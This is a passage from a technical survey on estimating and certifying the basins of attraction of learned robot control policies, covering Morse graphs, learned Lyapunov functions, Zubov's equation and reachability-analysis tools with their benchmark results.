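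The guarantee becomes weaker in return. With the LQR pendulum, a model fitted to 300 short trajectories wrongly placed 2% of the state space in the basin. Adding 900 more, chosen in and around the estimated basin, removed those errors and allowed a confidence level of 95%. That level applies to each cell's centre separately, so even if the model is correct, up to 5% of the centres could fall outside their predicted ranges. On a simulated lunar lander, whose behaviour did not fit the model's assumptions, the method wrongly placed between 1% and 22% of the state space in the basin.

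The statistical model also leaves the number of cells unchanged, so it does not make a grid in ten dimensions practical.

### Compressing the state first

A policy often keeps a robot's joints moving together, so that a few numbers describe most of its motion. *MORALS* relies on this to reduce the number of dimensions before building the grid. It trains three neural networks together on recorded trajectories:

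- An encoder compresses the full state into a few numbers, usually two, called the latent state.
- A decoder reconstructs the full state from the latent state.
- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the present one.

Training penalizes reconstruction and prediction errors. The method then divides the latent space into cells, keeps the cells that contain recorded states and the cells next to them, and builds a Morse graph using the dynamics network instead of the simulator. It classifies a new starting state by encoding it and looking up the cell it falls in.

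Vieira and colleagues tested the method on the 67-variable humanoid mentioned earlier, which tries to stand up, and on 96-variable recordings of a real three-fingered robot hand pushing a cube. They measured precision, the share of starts labelled as successes that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful starts that the method labelled as successes. For the humanoid, both were 91%. For the hand, precision was 90% and recall was 97%.

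These scores are less impressive than they look, because 80% to 90% of starts succeed under the two policies. When Vieira and colleagues gave the humanoid's latent space a third dimension, the method placed the entire space in the basin. Recall was then 100%, and precision was 89% because 89% of the test starts succeeded. If 89 of every 100 test starts succeed, the two-dimensional version correctly labels about 81 of them as successes. But it also mislabels about 8 of the 11 failures, so it gives little information about where the humanoid's basin ends.

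The evidence from smaller systems is stronger. With LQR policies, only 15% to 35% of starts succeeded, yet precision was 94% for a pendulum and 86% for a cart-pole, with recall of 85% and 77%. On harder versions of the two high-dimensional tasks, where the policies succeeded from 50% to 65% of starts, precision was 78% for the humanoid and 65% for the hand. Recall for the hand was 100%, so labelling every start a success could have given the same scores.

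The proof for the Morse graph applies only to the learned latent dynamics, for two reasons. First, the dynamics network makes errors, and without a known bound on those errors, a real trajectory can move between cells that no arrow connects. Second, many full states map to the same latent state. If one leads to success and another to failure, no graph in the latent space can separate them, however small its cells. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a conservative estimate of the true basin. Doubling their bound on L raised precision on the humanoid by only one point, to 92%, and cut recall to 56%.

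The attractors the method reports also depend on choices made during the analysis. The humanoid's original graph had 12 groups, which Vieira and colleagues merged into three categories: success, failure and undecided. They also restarted any training run that produced fewer than two attractors, so the two they reported for the humanoid are partly a result of the procedure.

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems that an evaluator can observe only through a camera. Its encoder compresses a short sequence of images because a single image does not show speed. On the humanoid, V-MORALS had an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.54 with two latent dimensions and 0.84 with three. The original method scored 0.91 and 0.94.

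The F-score ranking is misleading here. The original method's 0.94 comes from the version that labelled every humanoid start a success. With three latent dimensions, the image-based version found only 73% of the successful starts, but every start it labelled a success did succeed, which is more useful for deciding where a robot is safe to use. Unlike the original method, however, the image-based version needs training trajectories labelled as successes or failures. Its F-score also fell below 0.3, with either number of dimensions, when Aladin and colleagues added noise to the images.

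### Mapping only the states a policy reaches

Another way to avoid an enormous grid is to store only the cells that the policy visits. Gillen and Byl did this in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020) for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 12 state variables. They recorded the robot's state at the top of several jumps, then simulated one more jump from each recorded state under each of 25 different pushes. Whenever the robot reached a new cell, they added that cell to the collection, called a mesh, and simulated jumps from it under the same pushes. They continued until no new cells appeared. They treated all falls as a single final state.

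The number of cells in such a mesh depends on how regularly the policy moves. If halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2^D, then D is the mesh dimension, a form of fractal dimension. D is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a surface, and it can be fractional.

Training can also produce policies with smaller meshes. *Explicitly Encouraging Low Fractional Dimensional Trajectories Via Reinforcement Learning* (Gillen and Byl, 2020) divides the total reward by the mesh dimension of the trajectory during training, so repetitive motion receives a higher reward. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, this reduced a lower estimate of the dimension from 2.31 to 0.66, while the ordinary reward fell by only 9%, from 5,469 to 4,962. One policy repeated the same five states so precisely that five cells covered a trajectory of 10,000 steps. With noise added, the average dimension for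 policies trained this way rose to 1.51, still below the 2.38 of ordinary policies.

The change in reward also made most of the robots harder to knock over. With random pushes, failures fell from 21% to 3% for HalfCheetah, 17% to 10% for the hopper, and 20% to 0% for a two-legged walker, but with noisy sensors, the hopper's failures rose from 20% to 25%. Three of the ten walkers trained this way learned to stand still, which also gives a very small mesh and can pass a test that only counts falls.

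For the hopper, the smaller meshes remained smaller under pushes. The table gives the average number of cells for ten policies of each type, with cells 0.1 standard deviations wide.

| Training | Cells in mesh |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 2,975 |
| Ordinary reward, with noise | 2,133 |
| Reward divided by mesh dimension | 684 |
| Reward divided by mesh dimension, with noise | 297 |

Gillen and Byl then compared the best policy from each type of training with noise. The mesh dimension was 3.83 with the ordinary reward and 3.16 with the modified one, so halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by about 14 and 9, respectively. For a grid over all 12 dimensions, it multiplies the number by 4,096.

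The mesh also gives an estimate of how long the robot will stay up. Gillen and Byl built a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each cell to every other under a random push. When the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, is close to 1, the average number of jumps before a fall is about 1/(1 − λ₂). Their finest mesh for this test gave 110.2 jumps, but 2,500 direct simulations averaged 85. With that many runs, the sampling error is only about 1.6 jumps, so most of the difference must come from the approximation. Unlike a Morse graph, the mesh follows just one state from each cell and does not account for other states in the cell that might behave differently.

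A mesh of this kind covers the states that a policy reaches from its normal motion under a chosen set of pushes. These states may be only a small part of its basin. In the one-dimensional example, constant pushes of up to 0.4 move the state at most 0.4 from zero when the gain is 2, and at most 0.044 when the gain is 10. The higher gain would therefore have a much smaller mesh, although the basin is the same for both.

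## What can a learned Lyapunov function establish about a policy?

A Lyapunov function can prove that a policy recovers from every start in a region, including starts nobody has simulated. The proof depends only on how the function changes from one instant to the next, so it doesn't require long simulations or a rule for when to stop them. However, the region it covers may be much smaller than the basin. The conditions for the proof are also hard to check when the policy and the function are both neural networks.

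### Why a falling function proves convergence

Take the target to be the single state x = 0, and write V' for the rate at which a function V changes along a trajectory. For a closed loop dx/dt = f(x), the chain rule gives V' = ∇V · f(x). V is a Lyapunov function on a region around the target if it meets three conditions there:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V'(x) < 0 at every other state.

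If the policy acts in discrete steps, the change V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) replaces V'.

A sublevel set contains all states with V ≤ c. If it is bounded and lies entirely inside the region where V decreases along trajectories, a trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c.

The trajectory must also converge to the target. V keeps falling but never becomes negative, so it approaches some value m. If m were above zero, the trajectory would stay in the set of states where m ≤ V ≤ c. That set is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so V' has a negative maximum, −a, on it. V would then fall by at least a per unit of time and become negative after time c/a, which is impossible. Therefore m = 0. Since V is zero only at the target, the trajectory converges to it, and every start in the sublevel set lies in the basin.

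In the one-dimensional example, V = x² works as a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change, 2x · dx/dt, is −2x² for |x| ≤ 0.5 and −2|x|(1 − |x|) for larger |x|. V therefore falls for 0 < |x| < 1, stays constant at |x| = 1 and rises for |x| > 1. The sublevel set V ≤ c, which is the interval |x| ≤ √c, is valid for any c between 0 and 1, and together these intervals cover the whole basin, (−1, 1).

### Why the certified region is often too small

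A Lyapunov function V with the wrong shape can underestimate the basin. The lopsided motor described earlier, which pushes harder to the left than to the right, has the basin (−0.8, 1.6). V = x² falls throughout that basin, but its sublevel sets are symmetric, so the largest valid one stops at |x| = 0.8 and misses a third of the basin. Replacing x² by x²/4 on the positive side stretches the sublevel sets to the right and makes the largest valid one match the basin.

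With two variables, a poor choice of V can fail completely. Consider the closed loop

dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −y

Every trajectory converges, because y decays by itself and x then decays too, so the basin is the whole plane. But V = x² + y² rises at the state (1, 1), where V' = 4. Because the equations are linear, it also rises at (0.1, 0.1), (0.01, 0.01) and so on. Every sublevel set around the target therefore includes states where V rises, so this function can't certify any of the basin. V = x² + 5y² certifies the whole basin because it falls everywhere except at the target.

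A sublevel set can be certified only until it reaches a state where V does not decrease, so one bad direction limits the region in every other direction. Richards and colleagues call this a shape mismatch, because a quadratic V has ellipsoidal sublevel sets and few basins are ellipsoids. As with the humanoid's basin, a small loss of width becomes a large loss of volume when there are many dimensions. In twelve dimensions, a certified region 10% narrower than the basin in every direction contains only 28% of the basin's volume.

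A fall in V at one state does not prove that the state is in the basin, because the trajectory may go on to states where V rises. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that, for a levitated iron ball with three state variables, the set of all states where V falls was larger than any valid sublevel set in the target domain, and takes this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. That may be right, but the size of the set does not prove it.

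### Training a network as a Lyapunov function

A neural network can give V almost any shape, and training can fit that shape to the basin. Richards and colleagues did this in 2018 for a policy that was already fixed. They defined V as the squared length of a network's output and built the network so that only the target produces an output of zero. V is then positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, and only the third condition remains to be checked. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

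1. Find the largest level c for which V falls throughout the sublevel set.
2. Draw states from a slightly larger sublevel set and run the policy from each for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state safe if its run ends inside the certified set, where convergence is already proved.
4. Adjust the network so that V is below the threshold at safe states and above it at the others.

The loss for a state x with label y, which is +1 for safe and −1 otherwise, is

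max(0, −y(c − V(x))) + λ max(0, ΔV(x))

where ΔV is the change in V over one step. The first term penalizes states on the wrong side of the threshold. The second penalizes a rise in V and applies only to safe states, with a weight λ. The certified set usually grows from round to round, but the method does not guarantee it.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained the policy and V together. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is the average over sampled states of

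max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V'(x)) + V(0)²

The training loss for violations of the Lyapunov conditions is zero if no sampled state violates them, but there may be violations between the samples. A second program, the falsifier, therefore searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the state is added to the training data and training resumes. The procedure ends when the falsifier proves that no violations remain. An extra term in the loss favors functions that rise slowly with distance from the target, because their sublevel sets are wider.

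*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) reports that the certified regions in Chang and colleagues' experiments were in some cases 600% larger than those guaranteed for standard LQR controllers. Both the policy and the Lyapunov function had changed, so the comparison does not show how much the basin grew. The policies were also simple. Training started from the LQR policy, and *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), which extended the approach to neural network policies, notes that the policies in the earlier work were linear.

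The size of the certified region can also serve as the training objective. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, place a grid over the state space and count a grid point only if V falls there and at every grid point with an equal or lower V. One violation therefore excludes every point with an equal or higher V. Training maximizes a smooth version of this count, so a violation close to the target lowers the objective much more than one near the edge.

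They then surround each counted point with a small box and search the boxes for violations. If a box contains a violation, they discard its point and all points with higher values of V. They tested the method on two systems, each with two variables and no learned policy. In their plots, the learned regions are larger than those from quadratic functions. For one system, an oscillator run backwards in time, the learned region nearly fills the true basin.

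### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function does not show where the basin ends. If V stops falling at some level, the reason may be the edge of the basin or a poor choice of V. Zubov's equation, named after the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, removes this ambiguity. It asks for a function W that is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in a region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

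W' = −Ψ(x)(1 − W)

where Ψ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If such a W exists, the region is exactly the basin.

For the system dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² is a solution:

W' = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2x²(1 − W)

Here Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at |x| = 1, so the basin is (−1, 1). This is correct because x = 1 and x = −1 are resting points and the state diverges beyond them.

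The solution is built from V(x), the total of a cost Ψ along the whole trajectory from x. V is finite inside the basin and grows without limit towards the edge, because trajectories that start closer to the edge take longer to recover. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an unbounded function is hard to approximate numerically. The formula W = 1 − e^(−V) compresses V into the range from 0 to 1. For dx/dt = −x + x³, V = −ln(1 − x²), so W = x².

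In the running example, the same cost gives W = 0.88 at x = 0.9 and 0.998 at x = 0.99. A small error in W near 1 can therefore noticeably move the estimated edge of the basin.

A network can learn W by minimizing the difference between the two sides of the equation at sampled states. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) does this for discrete-time systems and adds a second loss term that compares the network's output with values of W from simulated runs. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses a version of the equation for stochastic systems, in which the region describes the probability of convergence.

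The exact solution would determine the whole basin, but a trained network only approximates it. If the network's final layer keeps the output below 1, W < 1 at every state, inside the basin or not. An evaluator therefore has to choose a level below 1 and check the ordinary Lyapunov conditions there.

### Samples, grids and proofs

The evaluator can check the Lyapunov conditions at random states, but a proof requires checking them on a grid with a safety margin or over whole regions at once.

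If V falls at all 10,000 states drawn uniformly at random from the region, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that states where V does not fall occupy less than 0.03% of the region's volume. As with recurrent sets, the share of starts that fail could still be much larger, because V may fall along every path to an unintended resting point and stop falling only there. Running the policy to the end from 10,000 random starts would bound the failure rate directly.

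Checking ΔV on a grid of states can show that it is also negative between them. Richards and colleagues use a condition from *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017). Suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point and ΔV changes by at most L per unit of distance. If ΔV is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative everywhere in between.

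The same check works for V' in the running example, where L = 2. With grid points 0.02 apart, every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, so V' must be below −0.02 at each point. Checking about 100 points this way proves that V falls for |x| between 0.11 and 0.99. As with the Morse graph, the proof needs a true upper bound L, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

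Other methods examine whole boxes of states. In the running example, take the box from x = 0.6 to 0.8, where V' = −2x(1 − x). Here x is at least 0.6 and 1 − x is at least 0.2, so V' is at most −0.24, which proves that V falls everywhere in the box. For the box from 0.9 to 1.1, the same reasoning doesn't rule out positive values, so the evaluator would split it into smaller boxes and try again.

Bound propagation verifies neural networks by carrying upper and lower bounds through each layer. Several of the studies here use α,β-CROWN for this. Chang and colleagues' falsifier used dReal, a solver that searches for a state satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof. If it reports a violation, the state it returns may only come very close to violating a condition, but the only harm is an unnecessary training example. Ledesma Martin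 and Pauli use a third kind of solver, which turns the network into a set of linear or quadratic constraints, some with integer variables.

Every stability proof based on a learned Lyapunov function is about a model of the controlled system. In one benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verification programs try to prove stability for a quadrotor, but a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's equations replaces them to make the problem easier. A proof would apply to the original equations only with a bound on the network's imitation error.

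### The gap around the target

The grid in the running example could not prove that V falls for |x| below 0.11. Close to the target, V' is −2x², which shrinks much faster than x, so any safety margin soon exceeds the size of V'. Spacing the grid points ten times more closely only reduces this limit to about 0.03. Rounding errors cause a similar problem for solvers, so most proofs leave out a small set around the target.

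A learned policy may also fail to keep the system at rest at the target. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined the code that Chang and colleagues released for steering a vehicle along a path. Its policy applied no steering at the target state, where the vehicle needs a constant steering angle to follow a curve. The target was therefore not a resting point, and no proof of convergence to it could be valid. The paper reports the same kind of error in another group's released policies. One of these, for a mass free to move along a line, pushed with 37% of its maximum force when the mass was at rest on the target.

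If V decreases everywhere outside a small ball, trajectories still reach the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, and they stay there. This is enough in practice if that sublevel set fits inside the target set. Li and colleagues use this in their proof by excluding an inner sublevel set V ≤ c₁ and proving that V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and an outer level c₂. Every trajectory that starts inside the outer set then enters the inner one and never leaves it.

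In the examples with two or four variables, the inner set fills less than 0.1% of the certified region, but that is partly because the certified regions are so large. For a pendulum with a strong motor, the inner set has an area of 0.36, the same as a circle of radius 0.34. If the set were that circle, the rod could stay 19 degrees from upright without contradicting the proof.

A separate argument can close the gap. Near the target, a smooth closed loop behaves almost like a linear one, and a linear system converges if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this test to the levitated ball near its target, where the largest real part was −7.48, and uses dReal for the rest of the region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to V, chosen so that V must decrease inside a ball around the target whose radius they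 can calculate.

### Certifying a policy that already exists

*Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) distinguishes verifying the Lyapunov conditions for a given policy and function from finding a policy and function that satisfy them. An evaluator measuring the basin of an existing policy may train the function but must keep the policy fixed.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) does this for policies trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. One task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor whose maximum torque is only a fifth of gravity's. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up speed, so it often moves away from the target before reaching it, which makes it hard to find a function that falls at every step. Earlier certified regions were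 usually small neighbourhoods of the upright position.

Long and colleagues allow V to rise for a while. With x₁ to x_M as the next M states, their condition is

(σ₁V(x₁) + ... + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x)

where the weights σ are not negative and average at least 1. At least one of the next M values must then be lower than the present one. Applying the condition again from that state gives a lower value still, and V eventually falls to zero.

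In the two-variable example, V = x² + y² rises at first from some starting states, so it fails as an ordinary certificate. But after three time units it is always below 37% of its initial value, so it works if the condition compares values far enough apart in time.

V is the sum of the reinforcement learning algorithm's own estimate of future cost and a trained correction. Another network chooses the weights for each state. The look-ahead was 15 steps for the pendulum and 20 for a pole that a moving cart has to swing up. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for three pendulum policies, and at all 1,000,000 for two cart-pole policies. A third cart-pole policy was left out because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states.

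These results suggest that the policies recover from almost the whole state space, but do not prove it. The checks used random samples and left out a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying reinforcement learning policies together with learned weights and certificates remains difficult for existing tools.

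### Training the policy and certificate together

Co-training adjusts the policy until a proof succeeds, so the proof applies only to the adjusted policy, not to the original. The adjusted policy might have a smaller basin than the original if training replaced an effective but complicated manoeuvre with a simpler one that is easier to certify.

Long and colleagues also co-trained policies, this time with fixed weights, and proved their results with α,β-CROWN. On a pendulum with a stronger motor, the certified area was 42.87 when V had to fall at every step, 76.68 with two steps and 89.59 with three. On a six-variable quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, the certified volume grew by only 10%, from 103.26 to 113.53. Using more steps makes verification slower, because the bounds must pass through the policy and the physics several times.

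Li and colleagues train the policy and V together in two stages. The first stage fits the network for V to Zubov's equation while training the policy to make V fall. Random states are poor training data for this. In the cart-pole experiment, almost all of them would lie outside the final region, which filled less than 1% of the training box. The algorithm therefore searches for states inside the current estimate of the basin and for states where V is close to 1. It also simulates runs from inside the estimate and enlarges the training box to contain all the successful ones. The second stage searches for violations and trains on them.

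The table gives average region sizes over five training runs. The last column shows the strongest check the regions passed and the time α,β-CROWN took for an example proof.

| System | Variables | Largest region from earlier methods | Region, Li and colleagues | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof, 3 seconds |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof, 4 seconds |
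| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof, 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof, 21 hours |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | Search found no violation |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search found no violation |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs all converged |

dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and gave no answer for the cart-pole. Proofs become much harder as the number of variables grows, and the largest regions in the table have the weakest evidence. For the six-variable quadrotor, a 58-hour computation proved that trajectories never leave a certain sublevel set, but not that they reach the target.

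Measuring by volume also makes the improvements look larger than they are. The six-variable quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the earlier one, but if the two had the same shape, the new one would be only 7.3 times as wide in each direction.

Some of the region sizes reflect the training box more than the physics. A limited force can stop a mass on a line at the target from any position and speed, so a good policy's basin has no edge, and the figure of 303 depends on how far the box grew before training stopped. For the pendulum with the weak motor, the box in one example grew to 27.6 radians in either direction, more than four full turns, and each turn is counted as new area.

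### When the search finds no certificate

A failed search for a certificate does not show that the policy fails. If the target is stable and attracts every starting state in the region, some Lyapunov function exists there, but the network may be too small to represent it, training may have stopped too early, or the bounds may be too loose to verify it.

Long and colleagues use an example from earlier work in which the exact condition for stability is known. The plant is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), and the policy minimizes the sum of x² + u² over time, with future costs discounted by a factor γ. A lower γ gives the future less weight, so the optimal policy does less to counter the growth of x. The closed loop converges from every starting state if γ is above 1/3. A standard method for finding a certificate succeeds only if γ is above 0.809. Looking two steps ahead lowers that limit to 0.623, and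 looking further ahead brings it closer to 1/3.

With γ = 0.5, each step multiplies the state by 0.72, so the policy recovers from every starting state, but neither the one-step nor the two-step method certifies it. Both methods consider only multiples of x², and every positive multiple is a valid Lyapunov function for this closed loop. The methods fail only because their test is stricter than the Lyapunov conditions.

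The experiments of Li and colleagues also show that a policy's sampled runs can all converge even when its certificate is invalid. After the first training stage alone, every sampled run for the cart-pole and the six-variable quadrotor converged, but none of the learned functions passed a search for violations. On the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often found violations even after the second stage, although more than a million sampled runs all converged. If those runs were independent draws from the region, the 3/N rule makes them strong evidence that fewer than about 3 in a million starts there fail.

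A violation is a state where V does not fall. The policy may still reach the target from there, as the two-variable example does from (1, 1), and running the policy from each violation shows whether it does. If a run settles somewhere other than the target, the policy has failed from that starting state, and no Lyapunov function can certify a region that contains it.

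## What does reachability analysis add to simulation?

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of start states at once, so its results also cover the starts between simulated ones. At each step it computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop could then occupy. If the enclosure ends up inside a set from which convergence is already proven, every start in the original set lies in the basin. A related method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the starts from which at least one policy could succeed, which simulating a single policy cannot show.

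### Following a set of starts forward

Forward reachability analysis works as follows:

1. Choose a set of start states, usually a box.
2. Bound the actions that the policy can output anywhere in the set.
3. Bound where the physics can take the set in the next time step under those actions.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape, such as another box.
5. Repeat from the new shape until it lies inside a set with a proof of convergence.

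The set in step 5 can be the largest valid sublevel set of a Lyapunov function, and *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) describes a way to compute it. Forward reachability analysis can then extend the proof to initial states outside that set.

Entering the target set is not enough, because the state may leave again. One standard benchmark is a cart on a spring, which the policy controls by swinging a weight. In two versions of the task, the cart has to reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on this task, and all four proved that the cart reaches this goal set. But a cart moving at 0.6 or faster crosses a strip 0.3 wide in at most half a second, so it cannot stay in the set. The proofs are correct, but they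 do not show that the starting states are in a basin of attraction of the goal set.

Reachability analysis can also prove that once the state reaches the target set, it will keep returning to it. If the analysis starts from the whole target set and the enclosure k steps later lies inside that set, the same argument applies to the next k steps, and so on forever. The enclosures for the steps in between bound how far the state can stray before it returns.

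### Why enclosures grow

The simplest way to bound the next state is to bound each quantity separately. In the one-dimensional example, the policy u = −2x outputs actions between −0.8 and −0.4 for starts between 0.2 and 0.4. If the analysis treats x and u as independent, dx/dt = x + u could be as low as 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 or as high as 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The true range is −0.4 to −0.2, because substituting u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x. The extra width comes from impossible combinations, such as x = 0.2 with the action the policy takes at x = 0.4.

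The error compounds over time. With time steps of 0.1 and the rate of change held constant during each step, the true interval shrinks by 10% per step, while the computed interval grows by 30% per step until it reaches the motor's limit. After nine steps, the true states lie between 0.08 and 0.15, but the computed interval runs from −0.75 to 1.13. This extends past the edge of the basin at 1, so the analysis cannot prove that any of these starts recover. It cannot even prove that the target set |x| ≤ 0.05 is a trapping region, because one step enlarges the computed interval to |x| ≤ 0.065.

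Symbolic bounds avoid this by expressing the action as a function of the state. If the analysis keeps u = −2x as a formula, x + u simplifies to −x and the range is exact. Where the policy is not linear, the analysis puts one straight line above it and another below. For starts between 0.4 and 0.7, which include the point where the motor reaches its limit, two such lines are

−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −(2/3)x − 0.53

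with the last number rounded. Adding x to each part gives a range for dx/dt of −0.5 to −0.3, which is again exact. Treating x and u as independent gives −0.6 to −0.1.

Splitting the start set also reduces the error. For starts below 0.5 in the example, the independent bounds on dx/dt are too wide at each end by the width of the start interval, so halving that width halves the error but doubles the number of pieces to analyse. An evaluator would need about 2,900 equal pieces to prove with independent bounds that all starts between 0.2 and 0.4 reach the target set, but only one with symbolic bounds. With n state variables, halving the width in every direction multiplies the number of pieces by 2^n.

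The shape of the enclosure causes a separate error, called wrapping error. If a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. If the analysis then rotates that box by 45 degrees in the next step and draws a new upright box around it, the area doubles again. After ten such steps, the enclosure has 1,024 times the area of the original square, although the square has not grown.

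### Methods for neural-network policies

Tools for neural-network policies differ mainly in how they describe sets and how they keep track of dependence:

- **Bound propagation**, already mentioned as a way to check Lyapunov conditions, uses linear bounds like the two lines above. It is fast and runs well on graphics processors.
- **Taylor models** describe the state as a polynomial in the start state plus an interval for the error. In the inner zone of the example, the state after 0.1 time units is 0.905 times the start state, with an error below 0.0001 for starts up to 0.4.
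- **Star sets** describe a set as a centre plus combinations of fixed directions, with linear limits on the coefficients. A common type of network unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones unchanged. If a set contains both, an exact analysis splits it in two.

Exact splitting can double the number of sets at every such unit. NNV, a tool based on star sets, therefore offers both exact and over-approximate analysis (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists other variants, including ReachNN, which approximates the network with a different kind of polynomial.

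Many tools combine these methods. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the physics. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation, while JuliaReach describes the output with zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved, for both the network and the physics.

Another group of tools turns the network and the physics into one large optimization problem with integer variables. These tools are precise but slow. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared two of them with their own tool, CLIPPER, on a unicycle model over 50 time steps. The two optimization tools took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds.

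CLIPPER applies bound propagation to the whole closed loop, so the bounds at later steps still depend on the start state. When the bounds are too loose, it splits either the input range of a single network unit or the set of states, which it can split at intermediate steps as well as at the start. On two benchmarks, splitting at intermediate steps as well gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the start set, with the same number of pieces.

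CORA was still faster on the unicycle, at 13 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping error explains the difference, because CLIPPER encloses the states at each step in an upright box and the set of states rotates as the unicycle turns.

### What current tools can prove

The 2026 ARCH competition tested four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of them took to complete a proof. In the attitude-control task, the tools had to prove that a rotating body avoids an unsafe set. The navigation task tested two policies for the same robot, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained using whole sets of states.

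| System | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
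| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |

How hard a proof is depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA took 12 times as long for the four-variable navigation task, with an ordinarily trained policy, as for the 12-variable quadrotor. Training the navigation policy on sets instead cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Both navigation policies reach the goal from every state in the starting set, so the difference in time does not indicate which has the larger basin.

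Splitting the start set into pieces accounts for much of the longer times. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's start set into 1,024 pieces. It split the navigation start set into 640 pieces for the controller trained the ordinary way, but only 25 for the one trained on sets.

The start sets are also very small compared with most basins. The unicycle's start set is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. Covering a region one unit wide in all four variables would take four million of these sets, or almost 11 months of computation at 7 seconds each. The quadrotor's start set is 0.8 wide in six variables, but the other six are fixed at zero. The set therefore has no volume in the 12-dimensional state space, and the proof does not cover a start with even a slight tilt.

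When a proof fails, it sometimes succeeds with a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor result only for a set a hundredth as wide in each of the six directions, which makes its volume 10^12 times smaller. For a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded with a set 40% as wide in each of four directions, or 2.6% of the original volume. The policy in that benchmark acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds has to include 500 actions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent actions make the enclosures looser.

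None of the tools solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark. CORA's enclosure grew rapidly, although the simulated runs looked stable. A failed proof is inconclusive here, because the system may never reach the states in the enclosure that violate the requirement. CORA therefore simulates random runs first, and if one violates the requirement, it checks that run with a separate proof.

The pendulum results show that the same network can pass or fail a requirement depending on how the model treats time. The angle had to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. Three tools proved this for a policy that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models a policy that updates continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum violates the requirement. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett move the physics forward in discrete steps and also list the requirement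 as false.

The networks in these benchmarks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The proofs cover only a few seconds, so measuring the basin would still require proving that trajectories converge from the final set.

### Working backward from the target

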